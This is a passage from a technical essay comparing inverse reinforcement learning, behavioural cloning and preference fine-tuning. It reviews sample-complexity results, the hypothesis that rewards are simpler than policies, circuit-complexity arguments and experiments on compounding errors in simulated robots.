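β log P(trajectory) = (total reward of the trajectory) − J*.

With β = 1, this is the exponential formula from before, and J* is log Z. If we average over the demonstrations and reverse the signs, one side becomes the quantity that IRL minimises, and the other becomes −β times the average log likelihood of the demonstrations, which behavioural cloning minimises. The two methods therefore rank the rewards in the class in the same order, so IRL over a reward class is exactly maximum likelihood over the policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in that class.

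This holds for any finite set of demonstrations. It also holds with random starting points, such as a language model's prompts, as long as IRL computes J* over the same starting points as in the demonstrations.

Conversely, behavioural cloning with any policy class is a form of IRL with one particular reward class. For each policy in the cloning class, the reward for an action is β times its log probability under that policy. The policy is soft-optimal for this reward without any planning ahead, because the best attainable future reward plus entropy bonus is zero in every state. This equivalence holds on finite data even if the dynamics are random.

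### When actions have random effects

With random dynamics, IRL over an ordinary reward class still agrees with maximum likelihood given unlimited data, but not on a finite sample. The two differ by a correction for luck. At each step, this correction is the difference between the value of the state the expert reached and the average value of the states the action could have led to. These differences average to zero in the long run, but rarely in any given set of demonstrations.

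Suppose an expert chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning a prize. In ten demonstrations the expert gambles eight times and wins three times. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so with β = 1 it gives a prize value of about 2.8, for which the soft-optimal policy gambles 80% of the time. The IRL objective matches the average number of prizes, which is 0.3 per demonstration. A policy that gambles 60% of the time would win that many on average, so IRL gives a prize value of about 0.8. The IRL estimate is lower because the expert was unlucky, winning three of the eight gambles instead of the expected four.

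Maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies makes better use of the data here, but it can be harder to carry out. The IRL objective is always convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions in which the likelihood objective is not convex. Two rewards have losses of about 1.29 and 1.48, while the reward halfway between them has a loss of about 1.64. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any IRL method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical when the dynamics are random.

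### How fast each method learns

Before this work, the guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning. The squared Hellinger distance between a cloned policy and the expert shrinks as 1/n, while the known bounds on the error of IRL shrank only as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain the faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They assume that the weights and the feature totals are bounded, and that different weights always lead to different behaviour. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, then with enough demonstrations the KL divergence from the expert to the learned policy is, with high probability, of order

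d / n.

If no reward in the class explains the expert, the bound also includes the divergence of the best available policy. When the dynamics are random, a larger number can replace d because the expert's feature totals are noisier.

The faster rate applies to the divergence between trajectory distributions, not directly to reward. Because a soft-optimal expert is stochastic, converting the divergence into a reward shortfall still gives a rate of 1/√n in general.

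They also prove a lower bound. Even if a learner knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood, that neighbourhood contains an expert for which the learner's squared error in the weights is at least of order βd/n, with probability at least one half. Errors in weights that have little effect on behaviour count for little in this measure. With deterministic dynamics, the lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm can't recover the reward much more accurately from the same number of demonstrations.

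Cloning reaches the same rate, since Foster and colleagues' bound for linear policies with d parameters is also about d/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two methods and conclude that, computation aside, the choice depends on which class can describe the expert with fewer parameters.

Suppose the expert in the maze is soft-optimal for a reward with two features, the number of moves and the number of dead ends entered. IRL then estimates two weights, while a cloner that learns separate move probabilities for each of the 100 squares estimates at least 300 numbers. But cloning is the better choice if the expert just has a habit of moving right, because a policy with one parameter describes that behaviour and there may be no reward based on those two features that produces it.

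Cloning can do much worse for a different reason in one setting, where the only rewards that matter are those in the reward class. IRL then only has to match the expert's average reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, rather than reproduce the expert's trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the resulting shortfall by twice the largest error in estimating the expert's average for any reward in the class, plus a term for the entropy bonus. They contrast this with a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) that common forms of cloning can accumulate errors that grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints.

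Foster and colleagues' guarantee offers little protection in such cases. Two deterministic policies that apply very slightly different forces have trajectory distributions that don't overlap, so the Hellinger distance between those distributions is at its maximum. IRL avoids the problem only if the dynamics are known or can be learned, and if the true reward is in its reward class.

### Which policies the learner searches

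With deterministic dynamics, IRL has no statistical advantage over a direct method that searches the same policies. The remaining dispute is over which policies each method searches in practice, and whether a direct method can be restricted to the smaller set.

Listing the permitted policies in advance works for the maze with 100 goals, but not for a large reward class. There, a direct learner would have to compute a new soft-optimal policy every time it adjusted the reward, which is the reinforcement learning problem that behavioural cloning was supposed to avoid. Cloning would keep its statistical efficiency but lose its computational advantage, leaving little reason to call it a separate method from inverse reinforcement learning.

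An ordinary neural network trained on demonstrations or preferences has no such restriction. It can represent policies that aren't optimal for any simple reward, and maximum likelihood may select one of them if it fits the data. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail when the reward class is small but the policy class is not. For preference data, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if they search the same set of policies, but argue that in practice they search different sets. They argue that this happens even when the reward model and the policy use the same network, because training tends to find a simple reward first. They know of no practical way to impose the same restriction on a direct method, except learning a reward and then optimising a policy for it.

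## Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis and its conditions

When a reward model and a policy can represent the same functions, the equivalence theorem implies that online fine-tuning has no advantage, yet in practice it tends to do better. Swamy and colleagues compared several explanations and found most support for one based on which policies each method searches. They suppose that a network trained on preference data finds a relatively simple reward, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for that reward. The two stages therefore return only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline fine-tuning searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

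On this account, the human data only has to identify the reward, and the policy can then be computed from that reward. In the version published in 2026, Swamy and colleagues conclude that online fine-tuning requires less data than offline fine-tuning.

In their maze example, a reward learner needs only enough comparisons to learn that people prefer walks that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a direct learner needs comparisons that determine the best direction in every square. With unlimited data, the reward learner's advantage should disappear, because the comparisons would determine the best move in every square and even a perfect verifier would add no information.

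### Maximum likelihood over fewer policies

Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem about this restricted search. Let R_sim be any subset of the reward class, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in R_sim. Assume the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy for every reward in R_sim. If online fine-tuning picks the reward in R_sim that makes the preference data most probable, and then computes that reward's soft-optimal policy, the result is the maximum-likelihood policy in Π(R_sim).

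The proof uses the exponential formula for the soft-optimal policy, under which an answer's log probability is its reward minus log Z. Since log Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, each reward fits the comparisons exactly as well as its own soft-optimal policy does, and the best reward leads to the best policy. (The first version of the theorem, from March 2025, also assumed that the winning policy's implicit reward belongs to R_sim. The proof doesn't need this, because subtracting log Z changes no comparison.)

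If the policy class lacks some of these soft-optimal policies, the two methods can return different results. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed which does better in that case, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. They judged a policy by its expected true reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the best policy, the two-stage method still finds the best one in the class. DPO can end up with a worse one, even in a variant that gathers new comparisons as it trains. But if the policy class contains the best policy and the reward class lacks the true reward, for example because it is too simple, DPO finds the best policy and the two-stage method may not.

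The theorem holds for any subset of rewards, simple or complicated, so it doesn't explain why training would find a simple reward or establish that the restricted search needs less data. Those claims are the hypothesis, and they need separate support.

Swamy and colleagues also express the hypothesis in terms from learning theory. They call a learner proper if it searches only the small class that contains the right answer, here Π(R_sim), and improper if it searches a larger class around it, here the whole policy class. Improper learning can save computation but can also require more data, and they suggest that in fine-tuning the savings aren't worth the extra data. In standard usage, "improper" means only that the learner may return something from outside the small class, which doesn't by itself require more data. More data is needed when the learner doesn't favor policies inside the small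 class.

### What has to be true

The hypothesis depends on five conditions:

- The reward must be simpler than its optimal policy. Otherwise a learner that starts with the reward has just as much to learn.
- The learner must use function approximation, meaning a model such as a neural network whose parameters affect many situations at once. With a separate table entry for every move, the advantage disappears, as it did in the maze.
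- The learner must need less data for simpler functions, even when its class also contains complicated ones. Reward models and policies usually share an architecture, so a smaller reward class can't be the source of the saving.
- The task must require planning over several steps. If one action completes the task, exponentiating and normalising the rewards gives the soft-optimal policy, so the policy is no more complex than the reward.
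- The second stage must come close to solving its problem. A simple reward is of little use if reinforcement learning can't discover how to score highly on it.

### Simple functions in a large class

The usual counting argument treats every function in a class alike, so it gives the same number of examples for reward and policy classes of the same size. An Occam bound can give different numbers for the two because it depends on how long a description each function needs.

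Suppose every candidate function has a description in bits, no description is the beginning of another, and the data contain no errors. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits all n examples has an error of at most

(L log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of its description. To see why, take a candidate whose error exceeds this bound. It fits all n examples with a probability of at most δ/2^L. Because no description is the beginning of another, the values of 1/2^L for all the candidates add up to at most 1. The probability that any such candidate fits the data is therefore at most δ.

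For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.95, a reward with a 1,000-bit description needs

(693 + 3) / 0.1, or about 7,000 examples.

A policy with a 10,000-bit description needs

(6,931 + 3) / 0.1, or about 69,000.

With preference data, the error would be the fraction of comparisons the function gets wrong. Both functions can belong to the same class. If the learner treated all 10,000-bit descriptions alike, it would also need about 69,000 examples to learn the simple reward reliably. It needs only 7,000 if it gives priority to short descriptions, for example by choosing the shortest one that fits the data.

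Whether neural networks have such a preference is an empirical question. Swamy and colleagues cite various studies in which large networks learned simple functions without needing more data than small networks would. They list several possible reasons, including that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights and that networks tend to fit smooth patterns before detailed ones, but they don't commit to any. They also acknowledge that the classical bounds often predict the behaviour of deep networks badly.

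The bit counts are illustrative, because nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a good judge of summaries. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, so the relevant count is the number of bits needed to describe the change to that network. A model that already writes well may need only a small change to its policy, and the saving would then be smaller.

### Why the policy can be more complex

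A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. The soft-optimal policy computes its probabilities from Q-values in the same way, so its logits equal its Q-values, apart from a constant that may differ between states but doesn't affect the probabilities. Fitting a policy directly to preferences is therefore in effect fitting a Q-function.

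Take answers of two tokens, where the first is A or B and the second is X or Y. Let AX have a reward of 2, AY a reward of 0, and BX and BY a reward of 1 each. The Q-values of the first token are

Q(A) = log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13

Q(B) = log(e¹ + e¹) ≈ 1.69,

so the soft-optimal policy starts with A 61% of the time. The average reward after A is the same as after B. A is the better start because the policy can then favour X.

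The logit for the first token therefore depends on every way of finishing the answer. If answers have 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, the sum for the first token has 50,000^19 terms, or about 2 × 10^89. The policy has to summarise this sum, while a reward model only has to score the answer it receives. The Q-function could still be simple, because a large sum can have a simple formula.

Suppose the only reward in the maze is 1 point for reaching the goal. Representing the reward requires only the position of the goal, while the Q-function depends on the route to the goal from each square. With a horizon of five moves, the Q-function is zero wherever the goal is more than five moves away, but with a horizon of 50, it has to distinguish good moves from bad ones over much more of the maze. For the same reason, Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online methods to grow on tasks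 that require longer planning.

A long horizon alone doesn't make the Q-function complicated. In a grid without walls, the distance to the goal is the number of rows plus the number of columns separating it from the walker. That formula is equally short for a grid of any size, and so is the Q-function based on it. The Q-function becomes complicated when walls force detours that the learner has to work out case by case.

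A reference policy adds another complication because the Q-function then averages over the tokens that policy would generate next, so it depends on the policy's behavior as well as the reward. A reward may depend on only a few features of the text while the matching Q-function depends on nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues, who point out this problem, call it the curse of the value function.

This is consistent with the one-to-one match between rewards and soft-optimal policies, because a policy can be harder for a network to represent than its matching reward. Suppose there are 2^1,000 possible rewards, and therefore at most 2^1,000 matching policies. If a network needs 10,000 bits to represent one of those policies, a direct learner that searches all networks of that size has 2^10,000 candidates.

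### Getting from the reward to the policy

Even an exactly known reward doesn't guarantee a usable policy, as the Ising model from physics shows. The model scores each string of +1s and −1s by adding up contributions from single positions and from pairs of positions, and makes the string's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This distribution is therefore the soft-optimal policy for a simple reward, the score itself.

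*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can generate new typical strings for some Ising models, even when given the exact parameters and a number of examples polynomial in the size of the model. In such a case, learning the reward solves the statistical problem, but generating samples remains computationally hard.

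The second stage is easier if the verifier can check partial work. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier that checks each step of a chain of reasoning can turn a weak generator into a strong one, as long as the generator has a small chance of producing a correct next step. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right 10% of the time. It would produce a fully correct answer about once in 10^20 attempts. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 200 single-step attempts. A reward model that scores only whole answers gives much less guidance, so reinforcement learning depends more on the initial policy sometimes producing good answers.

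The reward also has to be accurate for the answers that the trained policy gives. The Occam bound limits the average error on examples like those in the data, but training for a high score can push the policy towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates. Balcan and colleagues cite an earlier result on how the number of examples needed to learn a verifier depends on how reliable it must be. On a fixed distribution of problems and answers, a verifier that is usually right requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of the class of candidate verifiers. This standard measure of complexity is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer can require a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates. For a class of 2^1,000 verifiers, the first requirement is at most about a thousand examples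 and the second can be about 10^301, ignoring constants.

This is a worst case, and Balcan and colleagues avoid it by tolerating a limited number of wrong acceptances and training the verifier on the generator's own outputs. But in their main setting, an expert must mark the first wrong step in each of those outputs, which requires more human judgement. A verifier that is easy to learn may rank ordinary answers well but still be unsafe to optimise against.

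### Upper bounds and a lower bound

The figures of 7,000 and 69,000 are numbers of examples that suffice. A direct learner might need far fewer than 69,000, so comparing the two figures doesn't prove that learning the policy takes more data. Proving that requires a lower bound, which would show that direct learners fail with fewer examples.

Shi and colleagues prove one for a small artificial task. The policy writes two tokens. The first token has d features, of which only k affect its reward, and the learner already knows how the second token contributes. For n comparisons, a reward learner that exploits the small number of relevant features has a squared error of order

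k log d / n.

For DPO, the error is at least of order

d / n

once n is at least about d². The difference arises because the policy's logits for the first token include the value of what can follow, and this depends on all d features. For a comparable one-step task, the reward model and the policy have the same best parameters and Shi and colleagues find no difference in the data they need.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward learner's error is about one fourteenth of the lower bound for DPO, ignoring constants. But this reward learner is impractical because it has to consider every possible choice of ten features. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of order √(k log d / n). With a million comparisons, the three expressions are about 0.00007 for the impractical reward learner, 0.001 for DPO and 0.008 for the practical reward learner. The practical method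 may do better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO. The theorem does show that the reward model and the policy can need different amounts of data even when they have the same number of parameters.

### Why P versus NP isn't enough

Swamy and colleagues cite the widespread belief that P and NP differ to support their claim that rewards are often simpler than policies. But that belief is about the hardest cases as problems grow, and the prompts or mazes a learner faces may be much easier. It is also about the number of computing steps, not the number of examples a learner needs.

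A proof that P and NP differ would also not settle whether small circuits can solve the hardest problems in NP, because a different small circuit might exist for each problem size even if no single fast program handled all sizes. The 2025 version of the argument refers to circuit depth, but depth is a restriction only if size is limited too. Any yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit of depth roughly n if the circuit may be exponentially large.

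Cryptography provides clearer cases in which judging is easier than producing. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes a construction in which anyone can compute the probability of any outcome, but generating new valid outcomes is believed to be infeasible without a secret key. This difference disappears with unlimited computation, because one can then convert an evaluator into a generator and back. A learner could therefore learn whichever took fewer examples and convert it into the other, so neither would need more examples than the other.

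The same conversion weakens the Occam example. A program for the policy can consist of the 1,000-bit reward and a general planner that tries every possible continuation. If the planner takes 500 bits, the whole policy takes 1,500 bits instead of 10,000, and the bound falls from about 69,000 examples to about 10,400. Because the planner is the same for every task, a learner could include it from the start, and learning the policy would then take no more examples than learning the reward.

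The hypothesis therefore holds only if computation or circuit depth is limited. A neural network has such a limit because it computes each token with a fixed number of layers, so its weights have to store the results of planning in some other form. Writing out intermediate reasoning loosens this limit by giving a language model more computation before it answers.

This also rules out one possible explanation for why networks learn simple functions easily. Swamy and colleagues mention the idea that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours short programs however long they take to run. If it did, a direct learner would also favour the short program that combines the reward with a planner, and would gain little from learning the reward first. The hypothesis needs a narrower preference, for functions that are simple for a network to compute.

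### Rewards, policies and Q-functions as circuits

Circuit complexity can make this notion precise. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) construct tasks where the reward has a simple circuit but the value function (the best total reward available from each state) does not. They show that a circuit for the value function could also decide whether most bits in a string are 1s, which no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do. But an ordinary neural network can do this easily, so their result doesn't establish a gap for neural networks.

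Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much larger gap, which also applies to policies. Their main example uses the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause lists three conditions and is true if at least one of them holds. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP.

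In their task, the state contains the formula. The agent first chooses whether to try to satisfy it or to give up. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one and earns 1 point if every clause is true at the end, and nothing otherwise. If it gives up, it earns half a point. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute both the reward, which only requires checking the finished assignment, and the effect of each move, which fills in one variable. But the best first move is to try if the formula has a solution and to give up if it doesn't, so choosing that move requires solving the NP-complete problem, as does computing the Q-function at that move.

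Feng and Zhong extend the construction to every NP-complete problem. They show that a neural network with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can represent the reward and the rules of these tasks. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no such network can represent the optimal policy. They prove the same for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

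This formally supports the claim that rewards can be far simpler than policies. But the hypothesis doesn't cover these tasks, because reinforcement learning can't train a network to follow the optimal policy if no network of the permitted depth can represent it, however accurate the reward is. The hypothesis applies to easier tasks, where a network can represent the optimal policy and reinforcement learning can find it, but learning it from examples still takes more data than learning the reward. The theorems don't show how common such tasks are.

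Another of their examples complicates the argument about logits by showing that a complex Q-function doesn't always imply a complex policy. The agent evaluates a logical circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward if the final output is 1. An optimal policy is simple, since the agent can always evaluate a gate whose inputs it already knows. But the Q-function at the start depends on whether the output will be 1, and under another standard assumption a network with a constant number of layers can't compute this. The policy can still be simple because it depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, which can be much simpler than the values themselves.

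The soft-optimal policy can't avoid the difficulty as easily. If the output is 0, every sequence of moves earns no reward, so the policy chooses at random. If the output is 1, the policy favours moves that lead to the answer sooner. Matching these probabilities exactly would require knowing the output in advance. The argument that direct learners must fit a complicated Q-function is therefore stronger when they must be exactly soft-optimal than when they only need to perform well.

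Feng and Zhong also tested how well networks could fit these functions in four simulated robot tasks. They trained an agent for each task, recorded between 30,000 and 300,000 examples of its behaviour, and fitted networks of several sizes. In every task and configuration, the Q-function had the largest relative error, followed by the policy, and the reward and dynamics had smaller errors than both. These results are more relevant to ordinary learning than worst-case theorems are, because the networks learned from a finite sample. But they learned the reward from its recorded values, whereas an IRL method has the harder problem of inferring it from demonstrations.

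Feng and Zhong connect their results to the number of examples by citing bounds that grow with the logarithm of the class size, so this is again a comparison of upper bounds. They also note that the ordering doesn't hold for every task. If the dynamics are complicated and the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, including one that always makes the same move, and that policy is easier to represent than the dynamics. This exception hardly matters for text, but a robot may have to learn its dynamics as well as the reward, and the two together could be harder to learn than the policy.

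## The case that the benefit comes from interaction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might do better than behavioural cloning even if rewards are no simpler than policies. During training, an IRL learner runs its own policy and sees what happens after a mistake, while a cloned policy trains only on situations the expert reached. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) list three advantages of IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. It narrows a large policy class to the policies that are nearly optimal for some reward in a smaller class, it learns a reward that can transfer to new problems, and it lets the learner practise in the states it will later meet. If practice explains most of the results, the success of IRL is weak evidence for a generation-verification gap.

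### How errors compound

Training a cloned policy reduces its errors in the states the expert visits, but the policy then runs in the states its own actions lead to. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can hurt performance in a two-state task. The learner starts in state 1 and should stay there for all H steps. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it permanently to state 2, where it loses one point per step. The expert never makes the wrong move, but the learner makes it with probability ε at each step in state 1.

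The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the learner must have avoided it t − 1 times before. It costs the H − t steps that remain. The expected loss is therefore

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t), summed over t from 1 to H.

While mistakes are rare, (1 − ε)^(t−1) stays close to 1 and the sum is about εH(H − 1)/2. With ε = 0.001, a task of 100 steps loses about 4.8 points and a task of 200 steps about 18.6, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. (Once a mistake is almost certain, the loss can only approach H.)

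This calculation holds the error rate per move constant, rather than the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' log-loss analysis shows that the quadratic growth can disappear when the policy class contains the expert's policy. Swamy answers that the thesis mostly concerns learners whose policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Swamy also cites Li and Zhang's result that querying the expert during training saves human data, by a factor that grows with the horizon, if one counts labelled actions instead of whole demonstrations.

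Even with interaction, an IRL learner that makes the wrong move with probability ε in the two-state example loses exactly as much as a cloned policy with the same error rate. The two methods differ in how they measure their own error during training.

### Three ways to compare the learner with the expert

A moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions, such as the number of steps spent in state 2. Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by the functions whose expected values they match and the states in which they compare the learner with the expert:

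| Functions matched | States used | What the method needs | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The learner's and the expert's | Demonstrations and an environment | order εH |
| Q-functions | The expert's | Demonstrations only | order εH² |
| Q-functions | The learner's | An environment and an expert who answers queries | order εKH |

IRL belongs in the first row and behavioural cloning in the second. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, is an example of the third. The learner runs its policy, and the expert then gives the right actions for the states the learner reached.

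Here ε is the largest per-step difference between learner and expert under any function in the class, after scaling the functions to a common size. A reward is at most 1 per step, so a difference of ε per step adds up to about εH over the task. A Q-function adds up future rewards and can be as large as H, so undoing the scaling multiplies the loss by H again.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the learner can fall off a cliff only at the first step, and it loses one point for every step after a fall. Suppose also that both methods reach an average error per step of ε = 0.001. Cloning compares actions only in the expert's states, and the learner can make an error that counts in only one of those 100 states. It can therefore fall with a probability of up to 10%, which loses about 10 points on average. A method that matches rewards also counts the 99 steps the learner spends at the bottom, so the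 probability of a fall can't exceed about 0.1%, and the average loss is at most about 0.1 points.

Swamy and colleagues give examples that attain the first two bounds up to a constant, so a better analysis could not remove the factor of H between them. But the bounds don't measure how hard it is to reach a given ε. In the cliff example, IRL has to make falls a hundred times rarer to reach the same ε, which may take more demonstrations or more practice.

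The constant K in the third row measures recoverability. A task is K-recoverable if taking any one action, in any state, instead of the expert's usual choice changes the expert's expected future reward by less than K. In a maze without one-way doors, an expert who takes one wrong step can step back, so the mistake adds about two moves however long the task is. When a mistake can't be undone, such as stepping off a cliff, K is about H, and querying the expert has the same quadratic bound as cloning. Interaction therefore helps most where mistakes are reversible and the learner must learn how to reverse them.

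This definition depends on how well the expert recovers, even in states only the learner reaches. Swamy gives a weaker condition under which solving the IRL game still gives a good policy. There must be a comparison policy, possibly outside the learner's class, that earns about as much reward as the expert. The learner's class must also contain a policy that rarely departs from the comparison policy and makes only mistakes from which the comparison policy can recover.

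Practice can also help a learner that can't stop making a particular mistake. In an example from Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper, the expert walks along the middle of three rows, and the learner loses a point for each step in the bottom row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves down 10% of the time and its policies for the steps after that go straight. A cloned policy goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, and loses about 10 points on average over 100 steps. A learner that has tried out these policies learns to move up first, because a slip then leaves it in the middle row, where it loses no points. This advantage doesn't depend on whether the reward is simple.

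### Experiments with simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested their 2021 methods on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 2,083 to the expert's 2,154 on HalfCheetah, and 2,526 to the expert's 2,585 on Ant. Cloning had essentially solved both tasks, so neither interaction nor a simple reward could improve on it by much.

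On HalfCheetah, a reward-matching method called AdRIL learned a strong policy from 5 demonstrations and 500,000 steps of practice, while cloning needed far more demonstrations to do as well. In its simplest form, AdRIL's reward is 1 at every state and action in the demonstrations, slightly negative along the learner's earlier attempts, and 0 elsewhere. This reward is little more than a list of what the expert did, so it's more likely that AdRIL needed fewer demonstrations because the learner practiced in the environment than because the reward was simple.

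A smaller experiment shows that practice alone may not be enough. An expert flew a simulated drone through a forest, swerving left around some trees and right around others. A learner that imitated the average action flew straight into the first tree. DAgger did the same, despite practice and corrections, because it also learned the average action. The learner got much further when it was trained to match the expert on two quantities the researchers had chosen, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading. Here the human knowledge used to choose those quantities mattered more than interaction.

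### The cost of searching

Reward matching gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to compute. Suppose a task is shaped like a tree, in which each of H decisions leads to a new branch and only one final branch carries a reward. With two actions and 20 decisions, there are 2^20, or about a million, paths. A cloning method that receives the expert's state at each level has only 20 choices between two actions. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems, standard IRL algorithms need a number of interactions that grows as |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions, to bring the gap between their reward and the expert's down to half the maximum possible reward.

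IRL may have to repeat this search because the reward changes from round to round. In an example from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward player gives a point to the expert's final branch and another to an irrelevant branch. A learner that searches for the best policy under each new reward can spend most of its time in parts of the tree the expert never entered.

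The demonstrations already show where good behaviour leads, and Swamy and colleagues use them to shorten the search. One of their algorithms works backwards:

1. Place the learner in states the expert reached at the last step, and choose a policy for that step.
2. Place it in states from the step before, and choose a policy for that step while keeping the last one fixed.
3. Continue back to the first step.

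In the maze, the learner would first practise one move from the goal, then two moves away, and so on. Each stage requires a single decision, and it is enough to test it from squares the expert visited. The number of interactions per stage is at most of order

H³|A|² log(|Π||R|/δ) / ε²,

where |Π| and |R| are the numbers of policies and rewards in the two classes. A larger policy class therefore costs more practice, which no human has to supply.

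These resets bring back the quadratic loss because the learner has practised from the expert's states, but an early mistake in a real attempt may keep it from reaching them. The FILTER method therefore starts some practice attempts from expert states and others from the ordinary start. Its loss is bounded by the smaller of H² times its average error from the expert's states and H times its average error from the ordinary start. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that mixing the starts keeps both errors small.

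Every method received 25 demonstrations. Cloning matches the expert with this much data under ordinary conditions, so the experiments made the locomotion tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no such disturbances, so a cloned policy had no examples of recovery. FILTER outperformed both cloning and standard IRL in four of the five environments, which included two mazes without added disturbances. The locomotion results show that practice helps when the environment pushes a learner off the expert's path, but the test was designed to produce that situation.

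### Training on a mixture of data

An engineer can reset a simulated robot to the middle of a backflip, but can't easily do that with a real one. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) avoid such resets in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by training on both the expert's data and the learner's own.

Their argument starts from the observation that the learner doesn't need the best policy for each reward in the game. It only has to keep up with the expert. If the reward player uses a no-regret algorithm, the final mixture of policies satisfies

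shortfall ≤ (average shortfall under the chosen rewards) + H × (average regret of the reward player).

The regret term shrinks as the rounds continue, so a learner that has matched the expert on average across the rounds also does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward. It can therefore ignore branches of the tree that the expert never visited, even if the current reward assigns a point there.

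Ren and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. HyPE fits a Q-function to a mixture of expert and learner data. HyPER fits a model of the environment to the same kind of mixture, then resets the learner to expert states inside the model. On four simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, both reached the expert's level with fewer interactions than the other methods, and the advantage was larger on the harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 steps of practice, and the others used a million. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm trained on a similar mixture reached 90% of expert performance on four tasks after about 0.7 to 1.5 million steps, much sooner than it did without expert samples.

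The results on a large maze with the four-legged robot were mixed. The earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, never reached the goal. (Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's strongest maze results in 2023 had also relied on mixing in expert data, a detail missing from the 2023 paper.) HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning, and beat it only when the researchers added resets in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without resets, and matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

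With only 5 demonstrations on the walking tasks, HyPE still learned faster than the other methods that don't model the environment, but HyPER did poorly. Ren and colleagues suspect that this is too little data to learn an accurate model of the environment. Mixing in expert data mainly reduces practice and computation, so it can make a method much faster without reducing the number of demonstrations it needs.

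### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Earlier IRL methods could avoid either compounding errors or exponential search, but none was guaranteed to avoid both. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues looked for a condition under which one method could avoid both. The later version of their work, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), concentrates on policy classes that do not contain the expert's policy. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot may not be able to jump as high as the person it imitates.

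The main obstacle in this setting is computation rather than the number of demonstrations. If the dynamics are known, a tournament that compares every pair of policies finds a nearly best one from a number of demonstrations that grows with log |Π|. This is infeasible for neural networks because there are far too many pairs to compare. Without further assumptions, no efficient alternative exists. In an earlier lower bound that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use, the policy class has C members, where C can be as large as 2^H, and any algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy needs on the order of C queries, either to a simulator or to an expert who reveals Q-values.

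Their extra assumption concerns how much the learner can improve. For a given current policy and reward, choosing the best action in each of the expert's states would give some average improvement, but the best policy in the policy class may achieve less. The policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest such difference across all current policies and all rewards in the reward class. A robot can have a low error without copying the expert if it has other actions that are nearly as good.

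Their algorithm, GUITAR, combines the reward game with backward training from expert states. With unlimited demonstrations its shortfall is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log |R| / n),

where ε is the error of the policy optimiser and n is the number of rounds. More practice can reduce ε to 1/H, which makes the second term linear in the horizon, and more rounds shrink the third. If ε_Π stays below a constant, the total grows only linearly and the amount of practice isn't exponential. But ε_Π is a property of the task and the learner, so training can't reduce it, and in the worst case it is as large as H.

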